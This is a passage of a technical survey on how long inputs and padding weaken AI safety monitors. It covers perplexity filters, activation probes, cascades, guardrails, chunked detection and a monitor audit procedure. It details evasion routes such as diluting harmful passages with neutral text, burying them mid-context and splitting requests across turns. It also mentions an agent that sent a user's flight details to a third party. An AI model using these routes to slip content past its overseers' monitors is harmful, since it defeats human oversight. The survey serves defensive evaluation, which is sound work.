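The whole-prompt filter is also less sensitive to a string in a longer prompt, because the ordinary text dilutes the string's effect on the mean. Suppose a 20-token string has a mean surprisal of 8 and ordinary text has a mean of 3.5. In a 40-token prompt, the overall mean is 5.75 (perplexity 314). In a 1,000-token prompt, it is 3.59 (perplexity 36), close to the perplexity of 33 for ordinary text alone. A 10-token window inside the string has a mean of 8 in both prompts. Jain and colleagues made the strings less surprising, which also made them much less effective. Almost all of these strings passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one.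 The best window length depended on the length of the string, so a test of a windowed filter has to vary both lengths.

Short harmless prompts can cause false alarms because the model has little context for predicting their tokens, which can raise their perplexity. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) compared attack prompts with about 175,000 harmless ones and found that some harmless prompts had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. Many of these were very short, while the attacks were longer because each consisted of a complete request and an added string. A classifier that used both perplexity and length could therefore separate them better. Its F2 score, which weights recall more heavily than precision, was 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for the better of two fixed perplexity thresholds.

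The classifier still missed all 23 human-written attacks in the test, since they read like ordinary text. Length may also partly confound the results, because the other attacks all came from one method that produces prompts of similar length. An attack of a different length could fall outside the region the classifier learned.

Later tests confirmed that perplexity is too variable to use alone. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against unreadable attack text but poorly against readable text, and warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may cause false alarms. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), one attack raised the maximum perplexity in only 2 of 21 examples and the average perplexity in 9. Both measures varied so much between examples that any threshold would have produced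 many errors.

Two newer methods look for local changes instead. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* uses the probability of each token to find the suspicious part of a prompt. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) tests its detector on harmless and adversarial prompts with matched perplexities, then on harmless prompts with higher perplexities than the attacks. A detector based on average surprisal cannot do well on these tests.

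### Eight rules on one example

A probe gives each token a score based on the monitored model's activations, with positive scores suggesting harm. It adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed the activations. In the example below, a text contains a harmful passage of 20 tokens that score 4 each, the other 980 tokens score −1 each, and the threshold is 0. The table shows the sequence score under eight rules for combining the token scores, for this text and for versions with fewer or more harmless tokens. The last column replaces the harmful passage with a single token that scores 4 by accident.

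| Rule | Formula | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | One stray token in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Σsⱼ / n | 0 | −0.90 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Last token | sₙ | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Maximum | max sⱼ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Exponential moving average | max mⱼ, where mⱼ = 0.5sⱼ + 0.5mⱼ₋₁ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Attention | Σaⱼsⱼ / Σaⱼ | 3.2 | 0.45 | −0.81 | −0.90 |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest mean of 10 consecutive tokens | 4 | 4 | 4 | −0.5 |
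| Rolling attention | highest weighted mean of 10 consecutive tokens | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| MultiMax, one head | max sⱼ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mean falls to zero once 80 harmless tokens offset the passage's scores. Lowering the threshold to −0.95 would catch the 1,000-token text, but it would also flag harmless texts whose mean score is slightly above −1.

The last-token rule's score depends on where the harmful passage is, and would be 4 if the passage came at the end. In a real model, the last token's activations can also reflect earlier text. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, therefore add a question after the text asking whether it is harmful, and score the question's last token. This works on long texts only if the activations at that token still reflect the harmful passage.

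Dilution doesn't affect the maximum, but one stray token is enough to cause a false alarm, and longer texts are more likely to contain one. The exponential moving average reduces the effect of a stray token to 1.5, which is still above the threshold. With a smoothing factor of 0.5, the last five tokens carry 97% of the weight, so the rule is close to taking the maximum over very short windows. If token scores are independent, the average varies as much as a plain mean of three tokens.

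An attention probe learns a score sⱼ and a positive weight aⱼ for each token. The table uses assumed weights of 20 for harmful tokens and the stray one, and 1 for all others. With these weights, the passage outweighs up to 1,600 harmless tokens instead of 80. A fixed advantage in weight only delays the dilution, because enough harmless tokens will still outweigh the passage. A softmax probe works similarly but calculates the weights from the scores, with aⱼ = exp(sⱼ/φ). When φ is 5, a harmful token weighs 2.7 times as much as a harmless one, and the 1,000-token text scores −0.74. The result is close to the maximum when φ is small and close to the mean when φ is large.

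The maximum of rolling means gives the passage a score of 4 and keeps the stray token's score below zero. A window longer than the passage would lower the passage's score, to 1.5 with 40-token windows. Harmful tokens that are far apart would look like stray ones, so a test should include scattered harmful content as well as single passages. Rolling attention uses learned weights inside each window, so a harmful token can stand out even when the rest of its window is harmless, but so can a stray token with a high weight.

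MultiMax uses several heads, each with its own way of scoring tokens. It takes the highest score from each head and adds them up:

Σₕ maxⱼ sₕ,ⱼ.

With one head, adding up each head's maximum score gives the ordinary maximum over tokens. With more heads, accidental high scores on different tokens can add up. Suppose each of ten heads gives 0.4 to one stray token, a different one for each head, and −0.1 to every other token. No token's total across the heads is above −0.5, but the ten maxima add up to 4.

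### Whole-text and local signals

The rule that works best on short texts may fail on long ones. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used activations from Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations in which a mistake by the model could cause significant harm. On texts of up to 4,000 tokens, attention, softmax and mean probes worked best. Probes that used the maximum token score or the maximum rolling mean came close only on one set of medical dialogues, and last-token probes did consistently badly. They suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens, so a rule that uses only the highest-scoring part loses information.

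Even so, putting a high-stakes request inside a low-stakes one could lower the attention probe's score. A single word could also cause an error. The probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery as high-stakes because the question mentioned an emergency exit.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found the reverse ranking in detecting requests about biological weapons. Their mean probe did worse than the smallest language model they tested as a classifier, whose running cost was 0.6% of the monitored model's. The moving average and the probe with an added question did better than a classifier whose running cost was 2% of the monitored model's. They attribute the mean probe's weakness on long inputs to dilution. A designer therefore needs to know whether the harm belongs to the whole text or to a passage, and how long the texts will be.

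### Gemini probes on very long prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested much greater lengths in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026). They trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the 3,175 training examples were short prompts, and none had a long context.

They made long harmless prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, by combining users' coding requests with open-source code. They made long attacks in a similar way, putting a harmful request before the code, after it or just before the last block of code. The position matters because a rule that depends on the end of the text could look good if all the harmful requests came last.

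Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold to minimize a weighted average of error rates on separate validation data. False alarms on ordinary harmless prompts had a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5, so one extra percentage point of false alarms counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. All the validation prompts used to choose thresholds were short, so the test on long inputs measured how well both the probe and its threshold transferred to longer inputs. They trained each design 100 times from different random starting values and kept the version with the lowest validation error.

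The table shows the results for some of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to act as a classifier.

| Classifier | Missed short attacks | False alarms, short harmless prompts | Missed long attacks | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mean | 13.69% | 1.05% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Exponential moving average | 11.37% | 1.01% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 0.3% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
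| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 1.12% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 8.58% | 0.7% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 0.6% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 0.3% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

Results on short prompts barely predicted results on long ones. The attention probe and the 20-head MultiMax missed about the same share of short attacks. On long prompts, the attention probe missed 87.88% of attacks and raised no false alarms, as expected from dilution, while MultiMax flagged most harmless prompts. The paper's text describes attention probes as flagging too much on long inputs, but its table shows the opposite.

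Among the probes in the table that were trained without long prompts, only rolling attention kept both error rates low on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected this probe, which uses windows of 10 tokens, for their further experiments. The miss rates of the probes trained without long prompts are all multiples of 1/231, so the long test probably contained 231 attacks, of which rolling attention missed seven. With so few misses, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 6%, and the test can't show whether it or the moving average misses fewer attacks. But rolling attention raised false alarms on 10 of 812 harmless prompts and the moving average on 110, a difference much too large to be chance.

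The threshold only partly explains the moving average's weakness. In a second set of results, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, which favours higher thresholds. The moving average then missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 4.19% of long harmless prompts. Both rates were still worse than the selected probe's in the first set. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because the formula in the Gemini study averages raw scores, with no fixed limit on how much a single token can raise the average. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues first convert each token's score to a number between 0 and 1, which limits that increase to 0.5.

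A separate threshold for long prompts, which the study didn't test, might have helped MultiMax. The 20-head version missed no long attacks, so a higher threshold would probably still have caught most of them. Setting that threshold would require running the trained probe on long harmless prompts, which takes less compute than training on them.

### Training on long inputs

Adding long prompts to the training data cut the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%, with false alarms at 1.17%. The aggregation rule was the same, so the problem was the weights the probe had learned from short prompts. Training on texts of up to 10,000 tokens doesn't require weights large enough for harmful tokens to outweigh 900,000 harmless ones.

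But training on long examples raised the cost of training 22-fold. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory, so the training program had to keep moving them in and out. Rolling attention achieved nearly the same results on long prompts with short training data. Training on long examples may still be simpler for a team that trains one probe on texts of moderate length, but the extra cost matters more to a team that trains thousands of candidate probes.

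Kramár and colleagues searched through about 2,500 designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. The search started from an attention probe and arrived at rules similar to MultiMax. The final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts. The search used long prompts to decide which designs to keep, although the paper presents the result as a probe trained only on short prompts. This makes it weaker evidence that a probe can learn from short data alone than the rolling attention result.

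Handling length does not fix other weaknesses. The selected probe missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several conversation turns and 42.46% of requests that a language model had disguised as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51% and 20.65%, respectively. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques "do not significantly reduce" the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. The long test sets did not include attacks by people who knew the aggregation rule.

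### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap classifier on every text and an expensive one on only some of them. With two thresholds, the system accepts texts that score below the lower one, flags those above the higher one, and sends the rest to a language model. If the first stage sends on a fraction f of harmless texts, the average cost is

cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage.

If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the language model and sends it 5% of texts, the two together use 5.1% of the compute needed to run the language model on every text.

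This formula assumes that every text takes the same amount of compute to check, so it misestimates the compute needed if the probe's false alarms depend on length. Suppose one prompt in 100 has 900,000 tokens and the others have 1,000 each. If the first stage passes on all the long prompts and no others, the language model receives 1% of the prompts but 90% of the tokens.

Kramár and colleagues found that combining the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either alone. They put the cost at about one fiftieth of using Flash for every prompt. However, the paper gives the share of prompts the probe sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. At 8%, the cost would be about a twelfth, unless those prompts were unusually short. The reduction in error is also uncertain, because the error bars overlap widely and the plotted results come from trying many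 thresholds on the test data.

McKenzie and colleagues instead send the second classifier the texts whose probe scores rank closest to the median, and average the two classifiers' scores for those texts. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the second classifier, sending 40% of texts matched the result of using that model on all of them. But half the texts in their test sets were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between the classes. In ordinary traffic, where high-stakes conversations are presumably less common, the median text would be clearly low-stakes and this rule would send the wrong texts.

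A more accurate second stage can't catch attacks that the first stage lets through. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker may only need to get past the weaker classifier. Dilution makes this easier if the first stage averages token scores. The first stage therefore needs high recall at every length, while its false alarms mainly add computing time.

### Decisions while the model is still writing

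Some monitors check a response as the model produces it and stop it as soon as the score crosses the threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic. It reads each prompt together with its response, looking for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This helps with requests that someone has split across a long context, because the harmful content is often easier to recognize once the model begins to answer.

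The probe must score every token, but the training labels apply only to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text, and only one later becomes harmful. An ordinary loss, applied equally to every token, trains the probe to score the shared opening as harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. The loss on the opening is lowest when the probe gives it a 50% probability of harm, which is too high for a monitor that can stop a response at any token.

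Cunningham, Wei and colleagues change the training in two ways. They first replace each token's score with the mean over the last 16 tokens, which they call logit smoothing. They then weight the loss at each position t by

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ/τ),

where zₜ is the smoothed score, the sum runs over all positions, and τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

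A harmful exchange might have smoothed scores of −3 at 90 harmless positions and 3 at 10 harmful ones. With equal weights, the average loss is 2.75, nearly all of it from the harmless positions, where the probe's prediction doesn't match the label. With the new weights, those positions receive about 2% of the total weight and the loss is 0.11. The probe's scores on the harmless opening can therefore stay low while adding little to the loss.

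In a harmless exchange, the same weights penalize a single high score. If 99 positions score −3 and one scores 3, the high score receives 80% of the weight, which raises the average loss from 0.08 with equal weights to 2.46. This suits a monitor that acts the first time a score crosses the threshold, because one false alarm stops the response no matter how low the other scores are.

Harmless positions can dilute the weights too. If the harmful exchange had 10,000 harmless positions instead of 90, those positions would receive 71% of the weight, and the loss would again push up their scores. A smaller τ would reduce this effect. The analysis of the probe covers exchanges of up to 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't show what happens at the lengths in the Gemini study.

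Smoothing prevents one stray token from stopping a response, but adds a short delay. With the earlier scores of −1 and 4, the mean of the last 16 tokens is −0.69 after one high score and rises above zero only after four in a row. While the model is running, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use an exponential moving average instead, because it requires storing only one number rather than the last 16 scores.

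An attention probe can run in a similar way. Kramár and colleagues show that the program needs to store only two numbers per head, the current weighted average and the logarithm of the total weight. But each new token counts for less as the text grows. Suppose 980 harmless tokens, each with a weight of 1, have an average score of −1. A harmful token with a score of 4 and a weight of 20 would raise the average only to −0.9, while a moving average with a smoothing factor of 0.5 would rise to 1.5.

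Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the two changes on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack earlier systems. They set each threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A probe trained with neither change let through the most attacks, and each change reduced that number. A probe with both changes, using activations from every layer, let through about 1.4% of attacks. This nearly matched a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The attackers had not targeted this probe, so it might do worse against people who could test it directly.

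The final system is a cascade. The probe sends suspicious exchanges to the Haiku classifier, and the system combines their scores as

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of exchanges for further checking, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The full system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange.

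People spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, or 0.005 per thousand attempts. An earlier cascade without a probe had five in 569,000, or 0.009 per thousand, and the previous generation of the defence had 13 in 695,000, or 0.019 per thousand. The rates fall in the expected order, but with only one vulnerability found, the final system's true rate could be as high as 0.028 per thousand. The savings in computation are therefore better established than the gain in robustness.

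## Measuring how padding weakens guardrails

A guardrail is a separate model that classifies prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Most are language models that read the whole text along with some instructions and then write a verdict. Dilution can still happen inside these models, even though they don't average token scores as a mean probe does.

Language models move information between tokens through attention. At the position where the model produces its verdict, each attention head gives every token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a head gives each token of a 100-token harmful passage four times the weight of a neutral token. In a 300-token text, the passage receives 400/(400 + 200), or 67%, of the weight. If neutral padding lengthens the text to 10,000 tokens, the passage's share falls to 400/(400 + 9,900), or 3.9%. The verdict may still be right, because a model has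 hundreds of heads and some may give harmful words much more than four times the weight of neutral ones. Measuring how much recall a guardrail loses therefore requires experiments.

### Separating dilution from length

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) builds texts of 256 to 32,768 words from labelled prompts and responses in 17 safety benchmarks. In the first set, neutral Wikipedia passages surround the labelled passage, so its share shrinks as the text grows. In the second set, copies of an unsafe passage fill the whole text, so the text grows without diluting the unsafe content. If length alone made guardrails miss unsafe content, recall would fall about equally in both sets.

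| Text around the unsafe passage | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 |
| More copies of the passage | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 |

The averages cover 13 guardrails, using the stricter setting for the two that offer a choice. Most of the loss in the first set seems to come from dilution. But subtracting one change from the other doesn't exactly separate dilution from the effect of length, because repetition adds evidence as well as length. A guardrail that misses one copy can still detect another, which may hide part of the effect of length.

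*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence that length alone can do harm. The study added irrelevant text to short problems. With 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still repeat the relevant part word for word in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Models also did worse when the filler was blank space or when they could not attend to it. Neither of the two sets in *LongGuard* uses blank or hidden filler, so length may account for more than the 17.9 points suggest, although solving problems is a different task from judging safety.

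Recall also depends on where the unsafe passage is, which dilution alone can't explain. In prompts of about 16,000 words, recall was 31 points higher when the passage was at the beginning or end than when it was in between, even though it made up the same share of the text. The kind of filler made less difference. Six guardrails lost 41 points when the filler was chatbot conversations, 35 when it was computer code and 33 when it was Chinese text.

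### Differences between guardrails

The results vary widely around the average. In the next table, safe recall is the share of safe texts that the guardrail passes, and an unparseable output is one from which the test program could not extract a verdict.

| Guardrail | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Safe recall, 256 words | Safe recall, 32,768 words | Unparseable, 32,768 words |
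|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% | 6.5% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 50.3% | 67.2% | 77.8% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 14.5% | 92.1% | 98.3% | 0% |
| Nemotron Guard V3 8B | 78.1% | 16.9% | 86.3% | 54.1% | 36.0% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 56.9% | 39.7% |

Safe recall rose by only 1.3 points on average over all models and settings, although the paper's text gives this as a fall. The average changed little because two kinds of failure offset each other. Nine of the 13 guardrails labeled more texts "safe" as length increased, whether the texts were safe or not. The other four often failed to give a usable verdict, which Chen and colleagues count as an error for either kind of text. An operator can notice an unparseable output and try again, but a wrong "safe" looks the same as a correct one.

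A drift towards "safe" is partly a problem with the threshold. Llama Guard 3's false-positive rate fell from 7.9% on the shortest texts to 1.8% on the longest. If its scores are normally distributed with equal spread for safe and unsafe texts, a lower threshold for long texts could restore the 7.9% rate and raise recall from 14.5% to about 36%. That is still far below the 66% recall on the shortest texts, so the guardrail also became worse at telling safe and unsafe texts apart.

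Results on short texts don't predict which guardrails will work on long ones. WildGuard did better than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard at 256 words but detected almost nothing at 32,768. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports a similar split among seven models that monitored AI agents. Two of the models were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones. *Classifier Context Rot* reports that leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also miss dangerous actions more often when they monitor longer transcripts.

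Much shorter additions can also change a verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that look up documents and add them to a user's query. The study gave five guardrails 6,795 harmful queries, with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages. The passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. When the guardrails judged responses instead of queries, 8.4% of verdicts changed.

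Adding one document caused most of the changes in verdict, and adding up to ten caused few more, so She and colleagues think length is probably not the main cause. Dilution may still contribute, because even one document had at least 1,000 characters and could easily outweigh a short query. For Llama Guard 4, the share of changes that turned a correct verdict into a miss also rose from 55% with one document to 95% with ten.

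### From attention to the verdict

To find where guardrails lose the evidence, Chen and colleagues measured attention in six of them at the last input token, where the model computes its verdict. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the average weight on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. The text had become 128 times as long, so the heads still gave the passage far more weight than its share of the words, but not enough to make up for the added length.

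The output margin is the model's raw score for "unsafe" minus its raw score for "safe", so a positive margin produces an "unsafe" verdict. As neutral text was added around the passage, the average margin on unsafe texts shrank in all six guardrails, and more of those texts had negative margins. When copies of the passage replaced the neutral text, attention to the passage rose and the margins did not consistently fall.

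Attention, margin and recall could all fall as length increases without affecting one another. Chen and colleagues therefore computed partial correlations, removing the part of each measure that the logarithm of length predicts and correlating what was left.

| Pair of measures | Correlation | After removing length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the passage and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
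| Attention to the passage and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They come from 48 averages, one for each of the six guardrails at each of eight lengths, and the correction doesn't remove differences between guardrails. A guardrail with high attention and high recall at every length would raise the correlation even if neither caused the other. The link between margin and recall is also partly true by construction, since the sign of the margin determines the verdict. Chen and colleagues say the correlations are consistent with their explanation but don't prove causation.

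Their interventions are more convincing. On texts of about 8,000 to 32,000 words, the six guardrails had a recall of 47.8%. When the guardrails could attend only to the unsafe passage and their own instructions, recall rose to 70.2%. When they could attend only to an equal amount of neutral text, recall fell to 24.0%, so shortening the input doesn't help unless the unsafe passage stays in. Since the guardrails flagged that 24.0% without access to anything unsafe, not all of the original 47.8% was real detection.

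A second intervention changed only the 5% of attention heads that most consistently favoured the unsafe passage. Multiplying their attention to it by 2, 4 and 8 raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads slightly lowered recall. The selected heads therefore pass on evidence that affects the verdict, but boosting them raised recall by less than a third as much as hiding the neutral text did.

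### Two remedies

Chunked detection splits a text into pieces, runs the guardrail on each, and flags the text if any piece is unsafe. A 100-word passage makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word text but 39% of a 256-word chunk that contains all of it. Developers already use this method when a guardrail can't process the whole text at once. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a small classifier, can process only 512 tokens at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel.

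Chen and colleagues first run the guardrail on the whole text and keep any "unsafe" verdict. Otherwise, they split the text into chunks and run the guardrail again, using the chunk size that worked best on earlier test data for texts of that length and type. Averaged over five test sets, the score rose from 61.8 to 82.2 with one fixed chunk size per guardrail and to 83.6 with the full procedure, so looking up the chunk size added little.

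The other remedy sharpens attention in the selected heads. It divides each token's raw score by a temperature below 1 before the head exponentiates the scores to compute its weights. A temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio between any two weights. In the 10,000-token example, each harmful token would then have 16 times the weight of a neutral one instead of four, and the passage's share would rise from 3.9% to 13.9%. This remedy works without locating the passage, but it requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on guardrails that are available only through a company's servers.

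| Test set | Measure | No remedy | Chunks | Sharpened heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in neutral text | F1 | 64.9% | 82.0% | 76.4% |
| Attack prompts (MSJ) | Recall | 73.6% | 100% | 79.8% |
| Attack prompts (NINJA) | Recall | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| Long responses (Qwen3G-long) | F1 | 51.8% | 78.5% | 71.4% |
| Long responses (RShield-long) | F1 | 53.6% | 76.0% | 68.8% |

F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. The average gain over the five sets is 21.8 points for chunking and 12.6 for sharpened heads. Chunking improved Nemotron Guard V3 by 40.0 points but did not improve PolyGuard, which was already fairly robust.

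The two sets of attack prompts contain no safe texts, so a guardrail that flagged everything would also reach 100% recall. Some of the gain comes from repairing unparseable outputs. YuFeng-XGuard's recall on MSJ rose from 10.6% to 100% with chunks, but 88.1% of its original outputs had been unparseable.

Including the first pass, chunking processed 1.44 times as many tokens as a single run at 256 words and 2.94 times as many at 32,768 words. For sharpened heads, the ratios were 1.48 and 1.76.

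### What chunks do to false alarms

As with the maximum over tokens, false alarms become more likely as the number of chunks grows. The table gives average false-positive rates for the six guardrails.

| Words in the text | 64-word chunks | 128-word chunks | 256-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 21.8% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 1,024 | 30.8% | 24.9% | 20.8% | 16.6% |
| 4,096 | 44.3% | 35.2% | 27.8% | 22.2% |
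| 32,768 | 75.5% | 57.7% | 45.4% | 34.9% |

Increasing the number of 512-word chunks from one to 64 raises the false-alarm rate from 14.2% to 34.9%. If chunks trigger false alarms independently, a chance of about 0.4% per added chunk is enough to produce this increase. Ordinary documents may trigger more false alarms, because Chen and colleagues removed every Wikipedia passage that any of several guardrails flagged.

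Choosing the chunk size by length limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. On the main test set, the false-positive rate rose from 16.9% to 29.4% with chunking and to 21.9% with sharpened heads. This looks like a good trade under F1 because 58% of the texts in that set are unsafe.

Harmful texts are much rarer in most real traffic. The published averages imply that chunking raised recall from about 53% to 84%. Among 10,000 texts of which 100 are harmful, chunking would add about 30 detections and more than 1,200 false alarms. An operator with traffic like this should choose the chunk size with the best recall within a fixed false-positive limit, rather than the one with the highest F1.

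### Harm that no single chunk contains

Chunked detection misses harm when each chunk is harmless by itself. An AI agent might copy customer records to a temporary folder in one step and make that folder public forty steps later. Overlapping chunks would catch a passage that crosses a boundary, but not two steps that far apart. Every unsafe text in the main *LongGuard* set contains a single labelled passage, so its results are weak evidence about this kind of harm.

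Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a detector that takes in the agent's whole trajectory, meaning the record of requests, actions and tool results. It works in two stages:

1. A compressor processes the trajectory followed by 16 extra tokens, which it has learned to use for gathering evidence of risk. The activations at those 16 positions form a summary.
2. A reader processes the original trajectory again, followed by the summary, and outputs the probability that the trajectory is unsafe.

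Both stages train together on trajectories that each have a single label, so training can favour evidence that matters only in combination. The reader keeps the original text because the summary loses detail.

Hong and colleagues sorted trajectories by how the evidence was distributed. They compared TRACE with an ordinary classifier fine-tuned to judge trajectories and with MAGE, which keeps written notes of up to 512 tokens and updates them as the agent works. The table gives recall.

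| Evidence of harm | Fine-tuned classifier | MAGE | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most three unsafe spans in a long harmless text | 44.8% | 50.2% | 61.3% |
| An early cue and a consequence at least four turns later | 39.3% | 35.8% | 63.1% |
| Spans that are unsafe only in combination | 34.8% | 33.2% | 60.6% |

TRACE leads MAGE by 11 points in the first row and 27 in the other two, where chunking should do worst. This supports judging the trajectory as a whole, but the comparison includes no chunked guardrail and uses only one underlying model, Qwen3-8B. TRACE still misses nearly four in ten unsafe trajectories. In one of them, the user asked an agent to read an email, and the agent then looked up the user's flights and sent the details to someone else.

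The paper's length test measures only dilution. Hong and colleagues took 200 texts of more than 8,000 words, cut them into paragraphs and sorted these by relevance to the safety problem. They then tested progressively longer versions, each starting with the most relevant paragraphs. From the shortest version to the longest, the benchmark's safety rate fell from about 79% to 76% for TRACE and from about 78% to 55% for MAGE. Because the sorting puts the important paragraphs at the beginning, the test can't show whether a detector connects steps that are far apart.

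A further experiment tested whether the reader uses the summary. Replacing it with the summary of another trajectory with the same label and a similar length reduced accuracy from 92.1% to 82.5%.

TRACE took 183 milliseconds per trajectory, versus 155 for the fine-tuned classifier, and needed about twice as much memory. It requires the complete trajectory, so it is better suited to reviewing an agent's work afterward than to stopping the agent in time. The tests also limited trajectories to 32,000 tokens. An operator could run TRACE alongside chunked detection, which is better at finding a short unsafe passage, but acting on flags from either system would mean dealing with false alarms from both.

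### Padding tokens in a batch

Engineers also use "padding" to mean filler that gives all the inputs processed together in a batch the same length. Speech programs, for example, add zeros to short recordings. For texts, the filler consists of special tokens, which an attention mask should make the model ignore. If the mask is missing or wrong, the model treats them as part of the text.

In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) deliberately made this mistake in ten chat models by adding between 1 and 128 unmasked padding tokens before each prompt. Answers from the two Llama 2 models and Qwen 1.8B got much worse with four or more padding tokens, while those from the Gemma models hardly changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, large amounts of padding also made refusals of harmful requests less reliable.

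Himelstein and colleagues did not test guardrails, but many guardrails are fine-tuned versions of such models and could have the same fault. It would affect different texts than dilution does, because the shortest texts in a batch receive the most padding. A text's score would also depend on the other texts in its batch, so correcting for the text's own length could not fix it. A correct mask would. The fault can be detected by scoring the same text alone and in a batch with a much longer one. The two scores should be equal, apart from small rounding differences.

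## Auditing a monitor for length and padding

An outside auditor can find most length and padding faults without access to a monitor's internals. The auditor needs reliably labeled harmful and harmless texts, neutral filler, and the monitor's score or verdict for each text. The operator first fixes the model, the threshold and how the system splits long texts, because changing any of them can change the results. Both sides agree on the required error rates in advance. The examples below require a false-positive rate under 0.1% and recall over 80%.

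The audit has five steps:

1. Measure false positives and recall in each range of lengths.
2. Add neutral material to known texts and see whether the verdict changes.
3. Compare texts of equal length, and repeat content to the target length.
4. Count false alarms over whole texts or conversations.
5. Establish what any claimed guarantee covers.

### Step 1: errors in each length bin

The bins should cover every length up to the longest input the system accepts, because an attacker can choose to send an input that long. The operator can check the logs to see which lengths are most common.

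If the auditor finds no false positives in a bin, they can bound the false-positive rate with a rule that *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends to surgeons. If a complication hasn't occurred in n operations, and n is above 30, the upper 95% confidence limit for its rate is about 3/n. The rule works because an event with probability p has a (1 − p)^n chance of never occurring in n independent trials, and this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If the monitor raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless texts, the upper limit is therefore about 0.1%, compared with 3% for 100 texts.

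The table gives the number of harmless texts that a bin needs for a limit of 0.1%, depending on how many false alarms occur.

| False alarms | Texts needed, 95% confidence | Texts needed, 98.75% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 4,400 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 6,400 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 8,100 |
| 3 | 7,800 | 9,700 |

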